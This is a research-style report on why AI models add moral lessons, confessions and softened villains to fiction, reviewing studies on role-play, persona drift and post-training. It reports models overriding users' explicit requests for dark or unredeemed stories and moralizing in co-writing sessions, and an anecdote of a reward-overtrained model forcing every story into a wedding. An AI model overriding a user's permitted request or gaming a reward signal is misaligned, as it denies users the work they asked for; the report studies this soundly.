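The list of 30 features is some indirect evidence of the change. StoryScope's questions include plot arcs modelled on the earlier work with GPT-4, yet the list contains no arcs and no measure of how happily a story ends. To qualify, a feature had to show a substantial gap between human and machine stories, and the five models had to be reasonably alike on it. If recent models still all wrote many more happy endings than people do, a feature measuring this would probably have qualified. The evidence is not conclusive because a feature also had to contribute to the classifier's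 predictions, and one that overlapped with others could have dropped out.

No one has tracked the change directly. The 2023 plots were short film synopses, while the recent stories are several thousand words long and come from different prompts. GPT-4's horror plot also ended with a remark about acquired wisdom, so stated lessons are not new, but the cheerfulness around them has probably faded. A test of a current model should therefore check whether the character comes to accept what happened and whether the narrator explains what it meant.

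### Over-explaining as a fault of craft

A model might state its themes only because it handles subtext badly. If so, the narrator's remark about stolen money is clumsy writing and has nothing to do with moral improvement.

Writers' complaints fit this explanation. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a storytelling tool built with writers, cites earlier research in which writers criticized machine fiction for overly moralistic and predictable endings, as well as for repetition, cliché and a lack of nuance, subtext and symbolism.

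Models are also too explicit when no moral is involved. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, had models play a game based on the board game *Dixit*. One player picks a picture card and gives a clue, and the others try to identify the card. The clue-giver scores only if some of them succeed and others fail, so a good clue must hint at the card without giving it away. Over 100 four-player games, the clue was so obvious that all the other players found the card 59% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75% for GPT-5. For a card showing a dragon with several heads, GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department". These models gave clues that nobody understood only 1% to 3% of the time.

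When the models erred, they almost always said too much. They could do better when they knew more about their audience. Ahuja and colleagues gave two of the players a shared set of stories that the other two had not seen, and told them so. For the stronger models, the share of obvious clues fell by 30% to 50%. The models may therefore say too much partly because they have trouble judging what a reader will work out alone, and the same trouble could lead a narrator to explain an ending that readers had already understood.

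The machine stories in StoryScope were too explicit mostly about what the story means, so poor handling of subtext doesn't explain everything. If the models couldn't leave anything unsaid, they would also name characters' feelings outright, but the machine stories did this much less than the human ones. Explicit labels such as "felt afraid" were the usual way of conveying emotion in 8% of machine stories and 29% of human ones. The machine stories tended to use physical signs instead, such as a tight chest or cold sweat. They were also vaguer about other books, alluding to them where human authors gave titles and names.

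Bad craft also would not obviously push stories toward uplifting morals. A heavy-handed narrator could just as well announce that crime pays, or that the bookkeeper's brother was a fool to trust her. Clumsiness alone would not make protagonists less morally ambivalent or make more plots end in acceptance. Russell and colleagues measured how openly a story states its theme, but they did not report how often that theme is morally improving or consoling. A tally of the stated themes would be the most useful further evidence, and someone else could make one because the team has released all the machine stories.

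*LLMs Generate Kitsch* offers another explanation, that developers train models to produce what people like, and many people like familiar emotions presented in a way that is easy to understand. This would explain Sam's resolve even if nobody meant to improve the reader's morals. The study's results give this some support. Among readers who defined kitsch as writing that is easy to take in, 80% enjoyed the machine story more when they judged it the kitschier of the pair, and 52% enjoyed it more when they judged the human story kitschier. But the study covered only ten pairs of stories and did not ask about endings, so readers may have been responding to the smooth prose.

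The editing experiment with 278 Gemini stories cannot settle whether stated lessons are a matter of style, because the classifier barely relies on them. When Russell and colleagues retrained it without the whole group of features that includes stated themes and narrators' comments, its score fell by only 0.8 points. Editing the stories lowered the score by 1.6 points. The editing targeted redundant exposition among other faults, so it could have removed most of the stated lessons without a clear effect on the score.

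Comparing a base model with its fully trained version also provides a little evidence. In one example from the Olmo study by Li and colleagues, two beings made of air debate whether to intervene in a human crisis. The base model kept the tension of the debate, while the fully trained version condensed the decision into "a cleaner moral formulation". This is only one example, but the difference is hard to attribute to a general weakness with subtext, since the base model had less training in writing for readers.

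### What models choose when they plan a story

In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate preference from skill by having models choose story elements without writing anything. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 200 one-sentence elements in random order and picked the 20 most useful for a story. The main experiment consisted of 2,880 such selections.

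Among the ingredients that describe events, the models favoured those in which a character realizes or learns something. They chose these 2.15 times as often as the comparison group, which covered partings, fading ties and acts of forgiveness. They chose the group about quarrels, estrangements and reunions least often. This fits the StoryScope finding that resolution tends to happen inside the character.

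Another ten ingredients described a change of direction in someone's life. The models chose the positive changes 2.06 times as often as chance would predict, the negative ones 0.32 times as often, and the neutral ones 0.24 times as often.

The wording of the ingredients weakens the evidence for this apparent strong preference for uplift. Nearly half of the positive choices were a single item, in which a friend's confession leaves a character "irresistibly compelled to seek an unimaginable truth". Jung and colleagues classed it as positive, although it could easily open a thriller with a terrible ending. About another quarter were an item much closer to an edifying ending, in which a character "lets go of old attachments, hoping for renewal". One of the four negative items involved suicide, which models may avoid for safety reasons. The models chose neutral items, such as settling into a new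 job without excitement or dread, even less often than negative ones, so they may have been avoiding dullness as much as sadness.

The realizations are not especially comforting either. In several, a character discovers a loved one's secret life or loses the ability to trust. Jung and colleagues also did not have human writers make the same choices, and novelists might well favour discoveries too. The study is best read as weak evidence that models lean toward inner change, and almost no evidence that they lean toward moral lessons.

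### Moralizing while a story is being planned

An assistant can also introduce a lesson in conversation, before the story exists. In the co-writing study by Li and colleagues, the user opened each session by proposing to work out a story or poem with Gemini 3 Flash. The 24 sessions combined four forms (folktale, poem, children's book and novel) with six topics. Three topics were sensitive (a serial killer, a narcissist and a virus). The others were people who age backward, a book that rewrites itself, and making breakfast.

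In every session, the user said the hero should realize that lying was the only way to save the day. The three researchers judged by majority vote that the model had moralized in 6 of the 24 sessions (25%).

With so few sessions, the true rate could be quite different. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of sessions and z is 1.96. For p = 0.25 and n = 24, this gives a range from 12% to 45%. The model might moralize in one such session out of eight or in nearly half of them.

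More surprisingly, the model moralized in 5 of the 12 sessions on harmless topics (42%) and in only 1 of the 12 on sensitive ones (8%). Li and colleagues suggest that it wrote more freely about harmless subjects and kept its answers cautiously short on the others. If that is right, testing only sensitive topics such as murder and abuse would underestimate moralizing, and a harmless topic such as breakfast would be a better test. But if topic made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. The result is a reason to include harmless topics in a larger test, but it is too weak to support a claim about how the model behaves.

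Half of the sessions were for folktales or children's books, where a user may well expect a moral, so it may have been welcome in some of the six cases. The same researchers wrote the prompts, ran the chats and judged the results. Each chat also contained triggers for four other unwanted behaviours, so earlier exchanges could have affected the model's response to the lie.

The 25% is not comparable with StoryScope's 77% because it measures responses to a morally awkward suggestion during planning, while the 77% measures how often narrators comment on the theme of a finished story. A narrator can comment on a theme without preaching, and a model that lectures the user about honesty can still write a story without a lesson.

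A larger version of the co-writing study would not be difficult to run. If the true rates on harmless and sensitive topics are 42% and 8%, about 22 sessions on each kind of topic would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring the overall rate to within five percentage points would take roughly 290 sessions, preferably judged by people who did not help write the prompts.

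## Testing whether the assistant follows a darker request

When a user asks for a remorseless thief or an unpunished crime, an assistant that softens the story is overriding the request rather than falling back on a default. Most of the research is about characters. Researchers ask a model to play a villain and check whether it stays in character. They have studied endings much less.

### Playing heroes and villains

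Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had 18 models play 800 characters from fiction, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning as separate models. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four moral levels, and the test used 200 from each:

- moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*
- flawed but good characters, who mean well but may use questionable methods
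- egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm
- villains, who set out to hurt others or cause chaos, such as the boy king Joffrey Baratheon

Each model received a profile of the character and a scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A model judge then listed every departure from the character's traits and rated each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The character's score was

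S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of those ratings, Dₘ is the highest of them, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances of error in a long dialogue.

In one scene, a scheming queen named Maeve wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote their meeting as a shouting match. The judge deducted 5 points from Maeve for giving away valuable information and 3 for snarling and raging. GLM-4.6, an open model from China, wrote a battle of wits, and its Maeve lost 4 points for one reckless provocation. If Maeve spoke ten times in each version, she would score 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 in Claude's and 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 4.1 in GLM's.

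The average fell at every step down the moral scale:

| Moral level | All models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | 3.42 | 3.23 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 3.27 | 3.08 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 2.97 | 2.63 |
| Villains | 2.62 | 2.75 | 2.48 |

Almost three-quarters of the fall occurs between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. The bookkeeper is probably an egoist, since she steals for herself and lets the apprentice take the blame without setting out to hurt him. Models may therefore have nearly as much trouble with her as with a murderer. The pattern was much the same when Yi and colleagues reworded the prompt or switched reasoning on and off.

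General ability did not predict how well a model played villains. GLM-4.6 played them best, with a score of 2.96, but ranked tenth on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes comparing chatbot answers. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first on Arena but ranked 14th at playing villains. In the published scores for all 18 models, the rank correlation between Arena standing and villain performance is about zero.

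Yi and colleagues argue that safety training is the cause and that it affects the Claude models most. Those models' scores fell by 0.64 to 0.81 points from paragons to villains, compared with an average of 0.59. But Grok 4 Fast's score fell by 0.75 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 0.67, and Qwen3-Max gave the worst villain portrayals. The ranking alone is weak evidence about any one developer's training.

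### Why a low score may not mean softening

The judge penalizes any departure from the character, including a villain who becomes too violent, as Maeve and Erawan did. Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced manipulation with open aggression, which is poor characterization but doesn't make a story more edifying.

The scores for individual traits fit this account. Among villains, the average penalty was 3.55 for hypocritical characters and 3.54 for deceitful ones, but 3.33 for cruel ones. Models apparently write cruelty better than guile. A bookkeeper who screams at her brother when he mentions the flour account is still a thief, but she has lost the composure she needs to pass the bread at lunch as if nothing were wrong.

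Morality does not explain all the differences between traits. Loyal villains had an average penalty of 3.74, higher than that of hypocritical villains, although there were only 23 loyal villains. Even loyal paragons had a higher average penalty (3.43) than cruel villains.

The formula also makes comparisons sensitive to length. Four extra lines of dialogue add 0.6 points, about as much as the gap between paragons and villains. Longer dialogues also give the judge more to penalize, so the bonus may only offset this. Still, anyone reusing the formula should check that heroes and villains speak about equally often.

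All the models date from 2025 or earlier. In the version published in July 2026, Yi and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to games or to languages other than English. The main gap for this report is that the score does not show whether a villain relents or rages. A tester could fill that gap by counting how often villains show unrequested remorse or kindness.

### Reversing a character's morals

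Villains might also be hard to play for reasons unrelated to morality. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, using 211 characters and five open models. Immoral characters scored lower with every model. Whether a character was famous or newly invented made little consistent difference.

The researchers then rewrote profiles to reverse the characters' morals, keeping personal details such as age and occupation. In scenes with several characters, making a good character bad lowered the score by 22.2 points for Qwen3-235B and 19.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Making a bad character good raised it by only 3.5 and 1.8.

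If only morality mattered, the two changes should be about the same size. The rewriting itself probably did some damage, perhaps by making the profiles less coherent. If this damage is equal in both directions, the effect of morality is the average of the loss and the gain, which is (22.2 + 3.5) ÷ 2 = 12.8 points for Qwen and 10.8 for DeepSeek. The rewriting then accounts for a loss of about 9 points for each model. In the original profiles, the gaps between moral and immoral characters were 8.4 and 9.2 points. Morality therefore seems to have a substantial effect even after this rough correction.

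Scores fell most when the immoral content was in a character's motivations, particularly goals and moral outlook, and stayed fairly steady when it was in personality traits such as extraversion. A model might therefore keep the bookkeeper's dry humour but lose her determination to get away with the theft.

*RoleCDE* (2026) looks at decisions, which are closer to plot. When a role's values conflicted with ordinary morality, models tended to make the moral choice, even though the prompt had explicitly described the role. Of the findings on characters, this one is the most similar to a story ending with a confession at dawn that the user didn't ask for.

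Models can also fail by staying menacing when a player is uncomfortable. In *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026), simulated players talked to a menacing game character for eight turns. The model playing the character had to stay in character but respect any signal that the player was uncomfortable. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of conversations, while Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 overrode the player's safety signals in 58% and 62%. The players were designed to strain these rules, so the rates in ordinary play are probably lower. Haiku's failures were concentrated where players used controls to pause or leave the scene, which is when a darker model could do the most harm. A test that rewarded only menace would misrank the models for a player who wanted to stop.

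### Scoring an ending the user specified

No published study appears to measure how often current models write tragic endings, or endings in which a crime goes unpunished, when asked to. The nearest precedent is the experiment in which Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 write to a requested story arc, but an arc does not show whether anyone is punished for a crime.

The request should state an ending that a reader can verify, such as "nobody ever learns that she took the money", rather than just ask for "a dark ending". The tester generates several stories from each request and checks whether the specified event occurs in each story, whether anything later undoes it, and whether the narrator excuses it.

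| What happens in the bakery story | She gets away with it | Undone later | Excused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing money was the repayment of a loan | No, there was no theft | – | – |
| She escapes suspicion for two years, then confesses | Yes, at first | Yes | No |
| Nobody finds out, but she sends the apprentice's mother banknotes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Nobody finds out, and the narrator dwells on her brother's cruelty | Yes | No | Yes |
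| Nobody finds out, and she passes the bread | Yes | No | No |

Separate scores matter because small losses compound. Suppose the requested event occurs in 95% of stories, is not undone by the end in 90% of those, and is not excused in 80% of the stories that pass both checks. A checker who looks only for the event would report 95%, but the user would get the requested story only 68% of the time.

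The question about excuses should separate the character's reasoning from the narrator's. If a bookkeeper steals from her brother and tells herself he owed her the money, the reasoning is hers and makes her a convincing thief. The narrator excuses her when the story gives readers grounds to agree, for example by making the brother a bully they won't mind seeing robbed. A comment on the theme doesn't count as an excuse by itself, since human narrators often make such comments too.

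The same questions work for a requested tragedy. If the user asks for a story in which a child dies, the checker asks whether the child dies, whether the death turns out to be a dream or a mistake, and whether the narrator presents it as for the best.

The test also needs a control, because models sometimes fail to follow instructions that have nothing to do with morality. The tester can send the same request but ask for a confession, and count how often the bookkeeper doesn't confess. If 5% of those stories lack the requested ending, compared with 20% of the stories meant to leave the theft unpunished, the difference of 15 percentage points is a better estimate of steering than the full 20%. The tester should count refusals separately.

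A small sample can miss overrides. Even if none of 30 independent stories contains one, the true rate could still be almost 10%. The usual approximation for this upper limit is 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of stories.

### Characters who soften over a long role-play

Some users who role-play with models complain of "positivity bias", meaning that characters grow kinder and events turn out well whatever the scenario calls for. This evidence is anecdotal, and users are more likely to post about a villain who went soft than about one who stayed cruel. But evaluators also treat something similar as a known fault. The scoring guide in *DynSess* (2026) deducts points when a character gradually acquires "a generic AI tone".

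The closest controlled evidence comes from ordinary conversation. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) told three models to be sarcastic or cold and ran them through 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns each. A model judge scored each reply on 7-point scales. The table shows the average difference between each personality and the same model's normal manner.

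| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini lost about 60% of their sarcasm, while Gemini lost only 4%. All three grew warmer when told to be cold, though the change was smaller. These models therefore often soften the tone they are asked for, but not always.

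The results may not carry over to fiction. The conversations were about entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health, and sarcasm faded less than half as much in entertainment as in the other three. The user's lines were also written in advance, so the user never objected when the sarcasm disappeared, as a real player might well have.

The models may have lost track of their instructions, so the results don't show a pull toward kindness in particular. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because they gave less attention to the instructions as the text grew. Both explanations predict that a cold character will warm up. A tester could separate them by also assigning a character who is much warmer than the model's normal manner. If the warm character cools as quickly as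 the cold one warms, forgetting is the more likely cause.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers a little evidence by tracking how closely a model's internal activity resembles its usual assistant role. In three open models, some writing conversations began further from that role and then moved back toward it, while conversations about therapy and philosophy more often moved away. This is compatible with models softening their fiction, but the measure does not show what happened to any character.

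### A satire that stays unredeemed

Recent models can write endings in which no one reforms or is rescued. In July 2026 a writer gave Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's leading models, all his short stories and asked for a new one in his style. He published the result, "The Last Complainer", in *Experiments With Fable's Fiction*.

The narrator's job is to file complaints with the machine that runs the world. It thanks him for each one and changes nothing. After 31 years, the machine decides to replace him because he has begun to enjoy the work. He agrees to train his successor, a furious eleven-year-old, and expects to be happy in retirement. His last words are "I want it on the record that I object", and the machine sends its usual reply.

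Nobody defeats the machine or persuades it to listen, and the narrator passes his futile job on to a child. One commenter complained that the hero "learns nothing", a rare criticism of machine fiction. But the story also has traits that StoryScope associates with machine writing. The narrator accepts his fate and explains what it means, saying that "love is the end of dissent". A reader using a checklist might therefore mark the ending as edifying and miss the irony.

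Readers disagreed about the story's quality. One thought that with light editing it could rank in the top 10% of fiction on the site, while another compared it unfavourably with fourth-grade reading tests. These opinions don't show whether Fable follows dark instructions. The writer asked for his own style and did not specify a bleak ending, and the satirical tone may have come from his stories. One story also can't show how often Fable would write a bleak ending on request.

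### When dark stories change the model

Long exposure to dark material may also push a model away from its usual moral judgments. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave ten mostly older models negative stories before a standard set of multiple-choice moral questions. Of their 300 stories, 100 were adapted from real homicide cases and the rest were about everyday wrongs such as deception and invasion of privacy. Accuracy fell by an average of 12% to 31%. GPT-4.1-mini went from 60% correct to 49% after the homicide stories, while one Nvidia model barely changed. Stories told in the first person had a stronger effect than the same events told in the third person.

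The baseline had no stories, so some of the fall may come from adding a long text before the questions. Comparing the results with those for equally long cheerful stories would help rule this out. The errors went in both directions, with some models starting to accept conduct they had previously judged wrong and others starting to condemn harmless behaviour. The models read the stories rather than writing them, so the study does not show that a model asked to write a cruel character becomes crueller.

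Even so, the finding complicates the idea that models always drift back toward niceness. In the sarcasm experiment, the user kept making ordinary conversation, whereas the text here was grim throughout. If models tend to match the surrounding text, a villain might stay cruel as long as the player keeps writing cruel scenes, but soften if the player chats politely between them. A tester could check this by running the same villain through a polite script and a grim one of equal length.

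## Tracing the tendency to its sources in training

An assistant could have learned to add confessions and lessons from the books and web pages in its pretraining data, or from later training. To find out, researchers can check at which stage the tendency appears, then look for something in that stage's data or scoring that would encourage it. They have made more progress on the first step because a few developers publish intermediate versions of their models.

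### One model at four stages

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li and colleagues compared four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model: the base model and its successors after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each version wrote five continuations of every story opening. The openings were of four lengths and came from 3,023 *New Yorker* stories, *Tell Me a Story* and 100 StoryStar stories. All four versions share the same pretraining, so post-training is the main difference between them.

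A classifier then gave every sentence one of 28 emotion labels, which the researchers grouped into families. Their "conflict" family consists of anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. The table shows the percentage of sentences in each family for the *New Yorker* stories, leaving out a small residual group.

| Emotion family | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
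| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Neutral narration | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The base model wrote far more conflict than the human authors, and the final model wrote far less. Surprise and curiosity showed the same pattern, while neutral narration rose from 13% to 45% of sentences.

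Li and colleagues consider whether post-training works like a good editor, toning down an overwrought draft. They reject this idea partly because the final model is further from the human authors than the base model was. Their figures support that claim only for neutral narration, where the gap grew from 15.5 points to 16.4. The gap on conflict shrank from about 27 points to 12. The final model does overshoot, but the comparison with an editor is harder to dismiss than they suggest.

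The researchers also measured how far the subject moves from one sentence to the next, and how uneven those moves are. They calculated unevenness as the standard deviation of the moves divided by their average. It was 0.105 for the human authors, 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after SFT and 0.081 for the last two versions, 22% below the human level. The final model moved slightly farther on average than the human authors did, but it alternated less between dwelling on a subject and jumping to a new one.

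The opening also affected the final model's continuations less than the human ones. The combined share of conflict and surprise varied by 17.8 points between the three collections in the human continuations, but by only 3.3 points in the final model's.

Three other model families changed in the same direction, though Li and colleagues compared only their base and finished versions. On the *New Yorker* openings, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 67.6% to 38.9% for Qwen2.5-32B, from 68.4% to 35.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 55.1% to 32.8% for Gemma-3-12B. These three finished fairly close to the human figure of 41.0%, while Olmo finished at 20.7%. The fall seems to be general, but the size of Olmo's shortfall may be peculiar to how its developers trained it.

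### What the emotion counts miss

Sadness and warmth both rose only slightly after SFT, and the final model's stories were a little sadder and a little less warm than the human authors'. This suggests that post-training doesn't simply make fiction more cheerful, since sadness should then fall and warmth should rise. The pattern is compatible with the sombre, accepting endings that Russell and colleagues describe, but it doesn't confirm them, because none of these figures measures how a story ends or whether it has a moral.

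Emotion labels also don't reliably indicate what the bookkeeper does. If she passes the bread at Sunday lunch and nobody ever finds out, most of the sentences in the scene would probably be labeled neutral. The ending the user asked for could therefore look flatter than a tearful confession, whose remorse would count toward the sadness family.

The first step, from the base model to SFT, is the hardest to interpret because the prompt changed as well. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions were also asked to continue it "to its conclusion" in the same tone and style. Li and colleagues therefore treat this step as the combined effect of the training and the new prompt.

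The base model's long sentences may also have inflated its emotion scores. All four versions ran at a temperature of 1.2, which makes word choices more random than usual. For the *New Yorker* openings, the base model averaged roughly 41 words a sentence (498 words in about 12 sentences), compared with 16 for the human authors and 15 for the final model. A longer sentence is more likely to contain an angry word, and the classifier can give each sentence only one label.

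The later steps are a cleaner comparison because the prompt stayed the same. Between SFT and the final version, surprise and curiosity halved, from 26% to 13%, while neutral narration rose by 10 points and conflict fell by only 3. The best-supported finding is that the later stages reduced surprise and curiosity, mostly during DPO, the stage that uses preference data.

The classifier was right about 66% of the time when it sorted sentences into conflict, surprise, neutral and everything else. When Li and colleagues used its probabilities instead of its single best guess, the gap in conflict and surprise between human authors and the final model narrowed only from about 20 points to 17, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the labels.

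### Other models lose variety at other stages

A model that acquires a default ending must produce other endings less often, so research on variety is relevant too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks variety in the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 along three training routes. The Think route teaches the model to reason at length before it answers, and the Instruct route teaches it to answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The third route applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

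| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The first two routes use the same sequence of methods but different data. The Think model learned from the answers of just two other models and lost most of its variety immediately. The Instruct model learned from a broader mix and lost more of its variety at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine where the loss happens. The routes weren't independent, though, since the Instruct model began from the Think model's fine-tuned version.

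On story prompts, both routes cut variety by 63%. By one of the study's measures, 16 stories from the base model amounted to about seven distinct ones, while 16 from a finished model amounted to fewer than three. Yet a model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety but won only about half of their comparisons. A developer who looks at stories one at a time would therefore see a large improvement but miss the loss of variety.

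SFT was also the training stage that most increased predictability in two other model families. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had 7-billion-parameter models write very short stories at each stage, then used an unrelated model to measure how surprising each word was. After SFT, the stories were 9% less surprising for Olmo 2 and 25% less surprising for Zephyr. DPO did not reduce surprise further.

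*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports, however, that fine-tuning can increase or decrease variety, depending on the model and the data. So it makes little sense to blame a particular method without looking at the stories used in training.

Many of those stories come from other assistants. The Instruct route's fine-tuning data included answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4 rarely gave its film plots a tragic shape. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short background essay, argues that even models without preference training pick up ChatGPT's narrowness because so much training text now comes from ChatGPT. Edifying endings could spread from one company's models to another's the same way, but nobody has traced a case.

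Loss of variety also doesn't explain by itself why the favoured ending is edifying. A model that let the bookkeeper escape in every story would have as little variety as one that always made her confess.

### Rewarding happy stories on purpose

The simplest explanation is that raters reward happy or morally improving text. OpenAI researchers tested a deliberate version of this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a "positive and happy" way.

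GPT-2 read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more. Paid labelers saw four continuations at a time and picked the happiest. A reward model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. In the final test, labelers preferred the trained model's continuation to the original's for 88% of excerpts. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 did not improve the results.

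In one excerpt, three people walk up to a senior constable at a police station counter. They want to help villagers who are terrified of a group of men. The original model continued with ordinary dialogue, such as a polite request to speak to an officer. In all three of the trained model's published continuations, the policeman smiles, and in one his eyes twinkle as he listens.

The labels were noisy. The researchers agreed with the labelers' choice among the four continuations only 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Even so, a few thousand of these choices were enough to change the mood of the fiction.

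The experiment shows that a preference for happy text can change what a model writes, but not that today's assistants learned to write edifying endings this way. The researchers asked for happy text outright, and 24 tokens are too few for an ending. Ziegler and colleagues also found that the further they let the model move from its starting point, the higher it scored and the less natural its text became.

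A second-hand anecdote published in 2022 describes an extreme case. OpenAI researchers had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and every story it wrote led to a wedding party, whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended its story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

This probably happened because the reward model was a crude judge of happiness and scored weddings higher than other cheerful events. The anecdote comes without data, so it can't show how often this happened or how strong the training was. But it suggests that a model rewarded only for the mood of its text would end the bakery story with the brother's wedding, whether or not the user had mentioned a fiancée.

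### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

When reward training penalizes movement away from the starting model, the best possible result has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the given power. A small β means a weak penalty.

Suppose the starting model gives 30% of its stories a sad ending and 70% a happy one, and happy endings earn 0.5 more reward. With β at 0.5, the happy share is multiplied by exp(1), or 2.718, which turns 0.70 into 1.90, while the sad share stays at 0.30. Dividing 0.30 by the total of 2.20 gives 13.6%, so sad endings have fallen by more than half. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148, and sad endings fall to 0.29%, or about one story in 350.

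A reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to a modest preference for happy endings among raters. In the standard model of preferences, a rater picks the happy ending over an equally good sad one with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−gap)).

| Raters pick the happy ending | Reward gap | Sad endings at β = 0.5 | Sad endings at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 26% | 13.6% |
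| 62% | 0.5 | 13.6% | 0.29% |

With a weak penalty, training on the choices of raters who pick the happy ending 52.5% of the time would cut sad endings by more than half. Nobody reading those choices would notice so small a preference. Raters also judge each set of answers separately. A rater who sees one reconciliation can't know that the model ended its last fifty stories the same way, so the score doesn't discourage repetition.

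The same rating process can also favour the ending the user asked for. If the request rules out a confession and raters penalize stories that include one anyway, stories that follow the request score higher, and training makes unwanted confessions rarer. This depends on raters noticing the violation. A rater who skims an 800-word story and likes the warm last paragraph may reward a story that ignored the request.

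The formula describes the best possible result, which real training may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues found that their models were still well short of it after training on two million continuations. Values of β also can't be compared across systems, because they depend on how each developer scales the reward. The percentages above are therefore illustrations, not estimates for any actual assistant.

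### Raters' liking for familiar text

Raters' preferences could lead models to write edifying endings even if the raters don't care about morals or happiness. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people generally favour text that feels familiar and is easy to read, and that this tendency, which they call *typicality bias*, gets into the preference data.

To test this, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rate answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness score, and measured the probability a base model assigned to each answer. The more probable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The weight on familiarity, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

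If the reward includes this extra term, the formula becomes

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

Since γ is greater than 1, endings that were already probable become more probable relative to the rest, even when all of them are equally good.

A rarer kind of ending can become the most common if its members closely resemble one another. Imagine a base model that has three stock reconciliations, each with a probability of 10%, and 70 unusual endings, each with a probability of 1%. Reconciliation makes up 30% of its stories. Setting γ to 2 squares each probability, so the reconciliations add up to 0.03 and the unusual endings to 0.007. Reconciliation now makes up 81% of the stories. Bleak or strange endings become less common because their probability is spread across many different endings.

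Real endings rarely repeat word for word, so the example is much simpler than any model. HelpSteer also covers general requests to an assistant, where a familiar answer may be clearer, and equally correct answers may not be equally well written. We still lack evidence on whether base models assign edifying endings a higher probability than other endings to the same story. Anyone with a base model and a few hundred stories with alternative endings could test this.

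Model raters could make the problem worse if they share this preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested their models as judges at each stage of training and found little sign that training had increased the preference. When they asked which of two stories was better, each trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point. The data could not rule out growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

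Five points could still matter, because a judge that picks the stock ending 55% of the time creates a reward gap of about 0.2. With β at 0.1, that gap is enough to cut the share of unusual endings from 30% to about 5%. The finding is therefore less reassuring than it appears. Both judges were also small compared with those that leading developers use.

### A few thousand lighthouse stories
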